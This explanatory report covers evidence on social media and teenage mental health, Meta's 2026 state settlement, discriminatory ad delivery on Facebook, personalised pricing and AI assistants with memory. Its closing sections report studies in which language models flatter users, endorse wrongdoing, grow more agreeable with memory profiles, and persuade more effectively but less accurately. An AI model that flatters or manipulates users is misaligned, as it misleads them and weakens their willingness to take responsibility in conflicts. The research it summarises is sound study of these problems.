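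The results are harder to apply to teenagers because the participants in both deactivation experiments were adults. Participants also knew which group they were in, and they left during bitter election campaigns, when being online may have been unusually unpleasant. Their friends stayed on the apps, a problem that *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) examines. American college students wanted an average of $47 to give up Instagram for a month while others kept using it, but would have paid $10 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. An experiment that removes one person at a time measures the effect of leaving the app combined with the effect of missing out, so the benefit could be larger if everyone left.

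The college study avoids this problem because Facebook reached whole campuses at once. But it provides little evidence about personalised ranking. Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so most of these students were browsing each other's profiles. The researchers think the harm came from unfavourable comparisons with other students. If they are right, a social network can make people feel worse without any recommender system, and removing the personalised feed would leave some of the harm in place.

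### Is social media harming teenagers?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, author of *The Anxious Generation* (2024), argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the recent rise in teenage depression and anxiety. In a national survey, the share of American high-school girls who reported feeling persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, while social media became part of most teenagers' lives, and then fell to 53% in 2023. The US Surgeon General's advisory *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) cites a study in which teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health.

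Those facts are compatible with a large effect, but neither establishes one. Many other things changed after 2011, and teenagers may spend more time online because they are unhappy. In large samples, the link between use and well-being tends to be weak. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. Haidt and his colleagues object that this analysis combines Instagram with television and homework, and girls with boys. They find stronger links when they look only at girls' use of social media.

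Studies that follow the same children over time disagree about whether heavier social media use precedes depressive symptoms or follows them. In *The Longitudinal Association Between Social-Media Use and Depressive Symptoms* (2019), Heffer and colleagues found that Canadian girls with more symptoms of depression later used social media more, while heavier use did not predict later symptoms. Nagata and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, which followed nearly 12,000 American children. When a child's use rose above their own average, their symptoms tended to be worse a year later, but worse symptoms did not predict more use. The American study is much larger and compares children with themselves, which removes fixed differences such as family background. It cannot rule out that another change in a child's life, such as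 bullying at school, increased both their social media use and their symptoms.

Experts have interpreted the same experiments in opposite ways. *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (Ferguson, 2024) combined 27 experiments and found that using social media less had an average benefit of 0.088 SD, which was not statistically significant. Ferguson concluded that the experiments do not support a causal effect. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch replied that some of the experiments lasted only a day or a few days, long enough for people to miss their phones but too short for them to feel better. Ferguson's estimate is almost the same as the 0.09 SD in the 2018 Facebook experiment, so the dispute is more about whether the average effect is real and whether it matters than about its size.

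In the most authoritative review, *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population. The committee still thought that social media could harm some young people and help others. Scientific American notes evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it at all. The evidence best fits a small causal harm to the average user, with larger harm to some. The experiments make a large average effect on adults unlikely, but nobody has run an equally good experiment on 14-year-olds.

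### What Meta's researchers found

Meta has better data than any outside academic, and some of its staff reached conclusions less favourable to the company than its public statements. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal slides leaked by Frances Haugen. One reported that, among teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. The figure is often quoted as if it applied to all teenage girls. Meta pointed out that the same research covered 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that girls with those problems more often said Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Both findings rest on teenagers' own explanations of their feelings, which are weak evidence of cause.

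Meta also ran a deactivation experiment, a 2020 project called Mercury. According to court documents made public in November 2025, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and says its method was flawed. A week is short, and participants who had heard that Facebook was bad for them might have expected to feel better. But the objection about expectations applies to all the deactivation experiments, and Mercury's findings point in the same direction as the others'.

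At the states' trial in August 2026, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Whether Meta misled the public is a separate question from whether Instagram causes depression, because a company can hide worrying research that turns out to be wrong. The states' consumer protection claims depended heavily on what Meta knew and said.

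### From the first verdicts to a settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded one young plaintiff $6 million against Meta and YouTube, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. New Mexico had also taken Meta to trial early in the year, and a related case there ended in August with a judgment of nearly $1 billion, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. A jury's verdict about one person's injuries is weak evidence about the average teenager.

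The biggest case opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing its apps to be addictive to children, concealing the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. On 25 August the states showed the jury a 2023 slide about how Meta responds to regulation that read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The Meta employee who co-wrote the slides said he did not remember writing that one. The two sides filed a settlement the next morning, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify.

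Later the same day, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement and entered it as a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order. Several press releases and news reports still describe it as awaiting approval because they came out before her decision. States with cases in their own courts, such as Massachusetts, still need a separate judgment, and no state receives its guaranteed money until its own judgment is in place, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Meta denies liability.

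Totals for the deal range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion, apparently because they include different settlements. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) puts a related privacy settlement with most of the same states at $459 million. Adding that to $16.7 billion would give a total close to the $17.1 billion that Massachusetts announced. Adding Texas's separate $1 billion deal as well would give roughly Meta's figure of $18 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join.

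About 70% of the settlement money is guaranteed, or roughly $1.2 billion a year for ten years. That is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta pays the rest only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar restrictions and make matching payments. Keller knows of no precedent for this arrangement and describes it as a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok settled with Alabama a month later on terms that she considers weaker than Meta's. Alabama gets $116.2 million from TikTok immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too.

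### What changes for teenagers

The table lists the terms that Meta (2026) and the California Attorney General's Office announced, the latter in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), along with the Daily Journal's account of what parents can override. The terms cover users aged 13 to 17 in the participating states and territories.

| Feature | Starting setting | Who can change it |
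|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | Parent |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | Parent |
| Notifications in school hours | Muted from 8am to 3pm | Parent |
| Like counts | Hidden | Parent |
| Autoplay | On | Teenager or parent |
| Personalised feed | On | Teenager or parent |

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit, the night block and the muting of notifications, so teenagers can still reach friends and family. Meta must also interrupt people after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, though endless scrolling continues between these pauses. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the company has four to six months to introduce most of the protections and a year to improve its age checks. Most of the changes should therefore arrive between the end of December 2026 and February 2027.

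The time limit and night block last for five years. If TikTok and YouTube join, both measures last for ten years, the night block is extended to 10pm to 7am, and the time limit falls from two hours to one. However, Meta describes the one-hour limit as applying to each app, whereas the current two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined. A teenager who splits their time equally between the two could therefore still spend two hours a day on them.

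An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years, and Meta will share data on consenting users with a new research foundation. The data could eventually provide the missing evidence on teenagers. However, many families will get the new limits at about the same time, so researchers will struggle to separate the effects of the limits from those of other changes in 2027 unless Meta introduces the limits in a random order.

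Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways round the controls, and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise their accounts. Much depends on the default settings for these teenagers. They keep the two-hour limit because no parent lifts it, but they also keep the personalised feed unless they turn it off.

### Who has to choose the feed

EPIC's main criticism is that teenagers must still opt into the non-personalised feed, which is not based on a profile of their behaviour. Meta can keep collecting data about their behaviour and using it to hold their attention. EPIC would let platforms shape a feed using only preferences that users have expressly stated, unless an adult agrees to more. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the protections for sleep but said he was disappointed that the deal did not turn recommendation algorithms off by default (Ortutay and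 Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). Béjar compared the daily limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day, because it does not change what the feed shows them in that time.

Meta presents the arrangement as giving parents control. It will occasionally remind teenagers about the non-personalised feed, and parents can require it. The company also argues that restricting only its apps will send teenagers to other apps. The 2020 election experiments offer some support for this, as people with chronological feeds spent part of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube.

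Few people change a setting they have to find themselves. At the trial, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a reminder to stop scrolling that very few teenagers used when it was optional. Meta later turned it on for all teenagers, but they could still swipe it away. The reminders about the optional feed may slightly increase the number of teenagers who choose it. But if most leave the setting alone, the feed will have almost no effect on the average user, whatever its effect on those who choose it.

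American legislators have tried to go further. California passed a law restricting personalised feeds for minors, and Meta (2025) sued, arguing that the law unconstitutionally prevents it from curating posts for people aged 13 to 17. A court has blocked a Virginia law that set a daily limit of one hour. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that a voluntary agreement does not face the same free-speech objections. That makes it easier to obtain, but Keller objects that it also lets governments privately negotiate restrictions that the constitution might forbid them to impose, without giving affected users, including children, a chance to challenge them.

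The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer both adults and children a version of the feed without profiling. The Act also requires platforms to make such choices easy to find, and prohibits designs that manipulate users or distort their decisions. It does not require the version without profiling to be the default, so it is open to the same objection that EPIC makes to the American settlement.

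Facebook and Instagram returned users who had chosen a non-personalised feed to the personalised one when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that it broke the Digital Services Act. The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice and make the option easier to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. The American agreement lets teenagers set the non-personalised feed as their default, so they should not have to choose it again every time they open the app.

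## Who is shown job and housing adverts on Facebook

Facebook chooses which adverts to show people by predicting how they will respond, much as it does with posts. Some adverts offer jobs or homes, so these predictions can affect people's opportunities as well as what they read. For example, if the software predicts that a woman is unlikely to click on an advert for a lumber job, she may never learn that the job exists.

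### The advertiser's audience and Facebook's choice

An advert reaches people in two stages. First, the advertiser writes it, sets a budget and chooses an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. The budget rarely covers everyone, so Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the advert. Whenever there is space for an advert in someone's feed, the software holds an instant auction among the adverts aimed at that person. The one with the highest total value wins:

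total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a particular person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Facebook usually sets the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget.

An auction can turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees an advert. Suppose an employer bids $10 a click, and the software predicts that 1.6% of men and 1.4% of women will click. Ignoring advert quality, the job advert is worth 16 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 14 cents in one for a woman's. If the best rival advert is always worth 15 cents, the job advert wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. In practice, the value of the best rival advert varies, so the results are less extreme.

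Early criticism focused on how advertisers chose their audience. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, bought housing adverts that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Under a legal settlement in 2019, Facebook stopped letting American advertisers of housing, jobs and credit choose their audience by age, sex or postcode. But the settlement did not change how Facebook itself selected who within that audience saw an advert.

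### One audience, very different viewers

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to test that selection. They ran the adverts in each comparison at the same time, with the same audience and budget, so that all faced the same competition. Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people reached but not their race, so the researchers uploaded North Carolina voter records, using only white voters from some areas and only Black voters from others. They then inferred race from where people saw the adverts.

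Researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, to a list of about 1.8 million voters, half of them white and half Black. The audience for the lumber adverts was over 90% men and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor adverts was over 65% women and over 75% Black. The audiences for housing adverts differed by race but hardly by sex. White people made up an estimated 27% of those who saw adverts for luxury rentals and 49% of those who saw adverts for cheap homes to buy.

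An advert's picture strongly influenced who Facebook showed it to. An advert for bodybuilding went mostly to men and one for cosmetics mostly to women, but when Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures partway through, the audiences reversed within an hour. Click rates had not noticeably changed. The researchers then made pictures 98% transparent, so that viewers saw only a white square. When they aimed these adverts at all US users, the "masculine" pictures still reached an audience that was 58% male, compared with 44% for the "feminine" ones. Viewers could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified them and predicted who would respond.

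An advert's budget also affects who sees it. The same advert's audience was over 55% male on the smallest budget and under 45% male on the largest. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a low-budget advert loses more of the auctions for them. An auction could therefore produce a skewed audience even without predictions about who will click.

### Similar jobs at different companies

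Facebook could answer that more men than women in the audience were qualified for lumber work. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this explanation by advertising pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different proportions of women in their workforces. The percentages are those proportions.

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
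|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | A car dealership (18% across the industry) | A jeweller (62% across the industry) |

The researchers ran each pair of adverts three times on Facebook, with different audiences. In all nine runs, the advert from the employer with more women reached a significantly higher proportion of women. The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the advert, an instruction the company might have blamed for the gaps. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank but were still significant in seven of nine runs.

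LinkedIn showed no significant gap in eight of its nine runs, and in the ninth the gap went the opposite way. This is weaker evidence of even treatment than it seems, because LinkedIn hides the location of small groups, which the researchers used to infer sex. In one run, women accounted for 54% of the classifiable views of the Instacart advert and 49% of those of the Domino's advert. Each advert had fewer than 500 such views, so the test could easily miss a real gap of that size.

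The pairs rule out differences in qualifications better than differences in interest. Women may be more likely to click on an Instacart advert than a Domino's one, but a woman who would have applied to Domino's still loses the chance because other women clicked less often. Some people who weren't shown an advert may have found the job through a job site or a friend, and neither study measured how many missed out.

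### Discrimination without intent

This outcome can arise without anyone intending it. The employer asks for a mixed audience, Facebook's engineers build software to predict clicks, and the software learns from what earlier users clicked on. A feedback loop can then preserve the pattern, because women who never see an advert cannot show that they would have responded. They also have no reason to complain, because they don't know the advert exists.

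American law can cover such cases under disparate impact, in which a rule or tool that appears neutral disadvantages a protected group. For example, a minimum height for police officers excludes more women than men, even if nobody intended it to. A disparity alone does not settle a case, because the defendant can argue that the practice meets a genuine need, and the challenger can reply that an alternative would meet that need with less harm. Job applicants have used disparate impact in claims against hiring software. European law has a close equivalent called indirect discrimination.

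It is less clear who is liable when an advert reaches a skewed audience. Imana and colleagues note that the main US law against job discrimination may not apply to advertising platforms. Platforms can also invoke Section 230, which protects them from liability for what others post. That defence is weaker when the advertiser asked for a balanced audience and the platform's software produced a skewed one.

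### The 2022 settlement

The US government sued Meta over housing adverts in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, and the two sides settled at once. Meta paid $115,054, the highest penalty that the Fair Housing Act allows, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. That was less than 20 seconds of the company's 2025 revenue. The more important term of the settlement required Meta to build a "variance reduction system" to change who sees housing adverts.

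The system starts with everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It calculates each group's share of all the advert views in that audience, then compares this with the group's share of views of the housing advert:

variance = ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the two shares, across all groups)

If men and women each account for half of all advert views, but women make up 60% of the views of a particular housing advert, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. Closing the gap would mean moving a tenth of that advert's views from women to men. The system raises or lowers the advert's bid in later auctions to reduce the gap. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, but the model that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's race or sex.

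Meta must keep the variance by sex within 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by race within 10% for 81% of them. Meta also chose to extend the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement sets no targets.

### What outside tests found

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's system for reducing discrimination by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, one with the system on and one with it off. They switched it on by labelling adverts for things like golf and hair products as housing adverts. In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Variance by sex was usually small even without the system. The researchers had to estimate the target shares from the average of the adverts with the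 system on, which may make the system look somewhat more effective than it is.

But adverts with Meta's system on reached about 10% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser about 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair advert, fewer people in both of the groups compared saw it, so the system had narrowed the gap partly by reducing access for both. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the budget equally between Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, which suggests that a less costly alternative exists, although giving each racial group its own budget might raise its own legal problems.

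The system had much less effect on job and credit adverts, to which Meta extended it voluntarily, than on housing adverts. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair advert without the system, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit advert, and 43–44% when they labelled it as a housing advert. This was only one advert, tested on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applies a weaker standard to jobs.

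The housing targets have gaps as well. Every advert counts equally whether 1,000 or a million people see it, so Meta could meet the targets while leaving its most widely seen adverts unbalanced. The targets are also based on views instead of people. An advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by sex. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta has exploited either gap. The outside reviewer would struggle to tell whether it had, because Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the data it checks.

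The settlement provided for court oversight only until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though private plaintiffs can still bring them.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed "typically female professions" mainly to women, Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The Institute held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and corrected it. This makes Meta responsible for checking for skew itself, rather than waiting for outsiders to find it.

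The evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness, which paid to run real job adverts on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group that joined the complaint, explains that Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mostly to men and adverts for teachers mostly to women. She says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that sex was among the data its algorithm used. The Institute rejected a second claim, which alleged age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

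France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body can fine the company, so their decisions matter mainly as support for later court cases.

### Prices set from a profile

Firms can also use data about people to charge them different prices for the same thing, which is called personalised pricing. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings on firms that sell pricing tools, which together had at least 250 clients. The tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements to tailor prices or discounts. But the agency illustrated this with hypothetical shoppers, such as a new parent who is shown more expensive baby thermometers first, so its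 findings show what the tools can do more than how often shops use them that way.

In 2015 ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged different prices by postcode, and that Asian customers were nearly twice as likely to get a higher price. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised prices for business customers of ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site. They estimated that these would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price and leave customers as a whole worse off, although more than 60% of them would pay less. Different prices do not prove personalisation. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative reported that volunteers had seen Instacart prices for the same groceries differ by up to 23%, but Instacart said it had varied them at random. It is still conjecture that shops widely use intimate profiles to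 charge each person the most they will pay. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 may produce better evidence, because it requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

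## AI assistants that remember their users

Feeds and advertising systems choose among posts and adverts that other people have made. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes something new for each user, and it increasingly draws on a record of what that user has told it before. Personalisation can then change what a system writes as well as what it selects.

### How memory gets into a reply

A language model does not by itself keep a record of its users. To personalise a reply, the company's software adds text about the user to the question before the model processes it. The model generates its reply from the combined text, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

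OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, stored notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources the assistant may draw on. The assistant uses only the details that seem relevant to the question. It can add them to a web search, for example by including someone's diet in a search for restaurants. Memory can therefore affect which pages the assistant finds as well as what it writes about them.

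When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT mainly stored facts that users told it to remember. Since April 2025, a background process OpenAI calls "dreaming" has also compiled notes from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* shows two replies to the same request for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggested the waterfront, Chinatown and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. With notes that the user likes wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners, it suggested a day at the wildlife parks and advised skipping Sentosa.

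OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. Its score for following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Memory still fails fairly often, even on the company's own tests. None of the three tests measures whether memory makes replies too agreeable.

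Everyone who sees a post on a feed reads the same text, and people who think it is wrong can say so in public, but an assistant's reply usually has only one reader. Researchers can also compare the posts a feed showed with those it left out. They can't do the same for an assistant, because it doesn't pick its reply from a pool of finished ones.

### Dots, Muse and advertising

The newest assistants are agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026. They can browse the web, send emails and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots also act without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of an agent that notices a price cut on a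 television the user has just bought and prepares a refund request, and another that looks for flats that match the user's budget and preferences. Someone who relies on the flat-hunting agent may never learn which flats it passed over, much as people don't learn about the job adverts that Facebook never showed them.

Meta launched its own agent, Muse, in the United States the same month. Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, and remember friends' dietary restrictions when it plans a dinner party. Meta (2026) says that Muse asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. It is free for most uses, with paid plans for people who want it to do more.

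Both companies also run free chatbots, and they treat conversations with these differently:

| Assistant | Who uses it | Do conversations help choose adverts? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Free and Go plans | Most of its hundreds of millions of users | Yes. The current chat always can, and past chats and memory can if personalised adverts are on |
| Dots | Subscribers, from $20 a month | No, these plans have no adverts |
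| Meta AI | Over a billion people a month in 2025 | Yes, in most regions, apart from sensitive topics |
| Muse | People in the United States at launch, free for most uses | No, according to Meta |

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The adverts appear below replies and never near topics such as health or politics. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisers cannot see chats or influence answers.

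Meta also uses conversations with its chatbot to personalise feeds. Meta (2025) explains that, since 16 December 2025, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may see more posts about trails as well as adverts for boots. The company promises not to use conversations about religion, health, politics and some other subjects to show people adverts, but does not mention posts. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that Meta also records what other people tell its AI about a user. A friend's questions can therefore add to the profile of someone who never uses the chatbot.

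For now, the companies keep the agents with the deepest access to people's accounts separate from advertising. This separation is only a policy, and both companies changed their chatbot policies within a few months of each other. Meta can still use conversations with Muse for purposes other than advertising. By default, it can use people's queries to its models, though they can opt out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta has promised an encrypted version of Muse for which only the user holds the key, which would be a much stronger protection.

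### Does memory make replies more agreeable?

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much "sycophancy". Jain, Park and colleagues tested whether information about the user makes it worse (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025). For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot that the researchers had set up, sending an average of 90 queries each.

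The researchers then took ten disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They rewrote these as questions that any student might ask, each ending with a version of "Was I wrong?", and put them to five models. The models received either the question alone or the question with a student's whole chat history or a memory profile, which is a summary that software had extracted from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

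| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

On these estimates, a memory profile would raise Gemini's rate from 30% to about 75%. Oddly, in three models a summary had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because they supplied the summary with an instruction to personalise the reply.

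Other results also suggest that the models were not inferring what each student wanted to hear. Adding conversations that contained nothing about the student raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. Sycophancy did not vary significantly with how accurately a model could describe a student's personality. If the instruction causes most of the sycophancy, companies may be able to reduce it by rewording the instruction, while keeping memory.

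The study can't show how large the effect is in commercial assistants. Their memory features aren't available through the interface that outside developers use, so the researchers built a simple version. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched the majority view of three human judges 81.5% of the time. GPT 5.1, the newest model tested, was the only one unaffected by either kind of personal context, and Dots already run on later models.

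### Flattering advice and quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how agreeable replies affect the people who read them. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. If human advisers endorsed 40% of actions, for example, the models would endorse about 60%.

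In one example reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), describes an experiment in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. One possible explanation it gives for the effect is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider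 that person's point of view.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, and some may have apologised anyway once they had calmed down. The experiments also used models designed to be more or less sycophantic and did not test memory. Jain and colleagues link memory to more agreeable replies, and Cheng and colleagues link agreeable replies to less willingness to reconcile. No one has yet tested both links together in people using their own assistant.

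Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. This resembles the problem with ranking feeds by engagement. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings, or judges it by how often they come back, may make it more flattering without intending to. OpenAI says that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, which removes one incentive towards flattery but not those created by ratings and return visits.

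### Personal data and persuasion

An assistant that holds a lot of information about someone might also be better at changing their mind. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024) tested this in short online debates with 820 people. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of each group, one side received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and education. People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human who didn't have them. If half of the people in those human debates moved, nearly 65% would move with GPT-4.

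Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalisation made less difference than extra training to make a model persuasive, which increased its effect by up to 51%, or changes to its written instructions, which increased it by up to 27%.

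The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 81.7% comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it. It therefore combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. GPT-4 without the data also did better than the human debaters, though not by a statistically significant margin. With only about 200 people in each of the four groups, the study could not precisely estimate how much the data contributed. The percentages also measure different things, since Salvi and colleagues report the odds that someone moved towards their opponent, while Hackenburg and colleagues report how much more persuasive each method made a model.

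Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest why personal data might add little. The most persuasive methods worked by getting models to produce large amounts of relevant information. If that persuades most people, there is less to gain from tailoring arguments to individuals. The same methods made the models less accurate, based on a check of 466,769 of their factual claims. A persuasive assistant could therefore mislead all its users without personalisation.

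The larger experiments deserve more weight on whether personal data helps with persuasion. But neither team tested an assistant with years of someone's conversations and access to their email, which would reveal far more than age and education. Nor did they test one that people had come to trust over months of use.

### Political questions

People who ask an assistant about politics may not all get the same information. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including immigration and taxes. Students rated two explanations per topic, one written with their chat history and one without, for how closely they matched their politics. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings. But GPT 4.1 Mini could describe the politics of 71% of the students reasonably well from their chats, and Claude Sonnet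 4 could do so for 45%. When a model's description was very accurate, its explanations matched the student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

That is a modest version of a filter bubble. A liberal and a conservative who ask what the government could do about immigration might each read about a policy they already like. On a feed, they could notice that most posts came from one side. An assistant gives one answer in a neutral tone, and the user does not see what it would have written for someone else.

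The students had not set out to discuss politics with the chatbot, so the models had to infer their views from ordinary conversations. An assistant with a longer history and access to email might do this more accurately. But 38 students are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers did not measure whether reading agreeable explanations changed anyone's views.

### Companions and loneliness

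People also talk to AI about their private lives. Some students in the study by Jain and colleagues discussed their emotional well-being with the chatbot, and other people use AI as a companion. If companion users are lonelier than others, the cause is as hard to establish as it is for social media and depression. Lonely people may turn to AI because they have nobody else to talk to, or time with AI may replace time with friends. If loneliness comes first, taking the companion away could make things worse.

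Cheng and colleagues' results suggest one way AI could cause loneliness. Someone who hears after every quarrel that they were right may make up with fewer friends. To test whether this happens, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use an AI companion or go without one for some months, as others have done with Facebook and Instagram. They could also vary how agreeable the companion is, since one that encourages people to call their friends might make them less lonely.

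### What outsiders cannot measure

Nobody outside the companies can say how often memory changes an assistant's answers, or in which direction. Researchers studying feeds have relied heavily on automated accounts that copy real people's viewing. To imitate someone who has used ChatGPT for two years, researchers would have to invent two years of plausible conversations in which each message responds to the previous reply.

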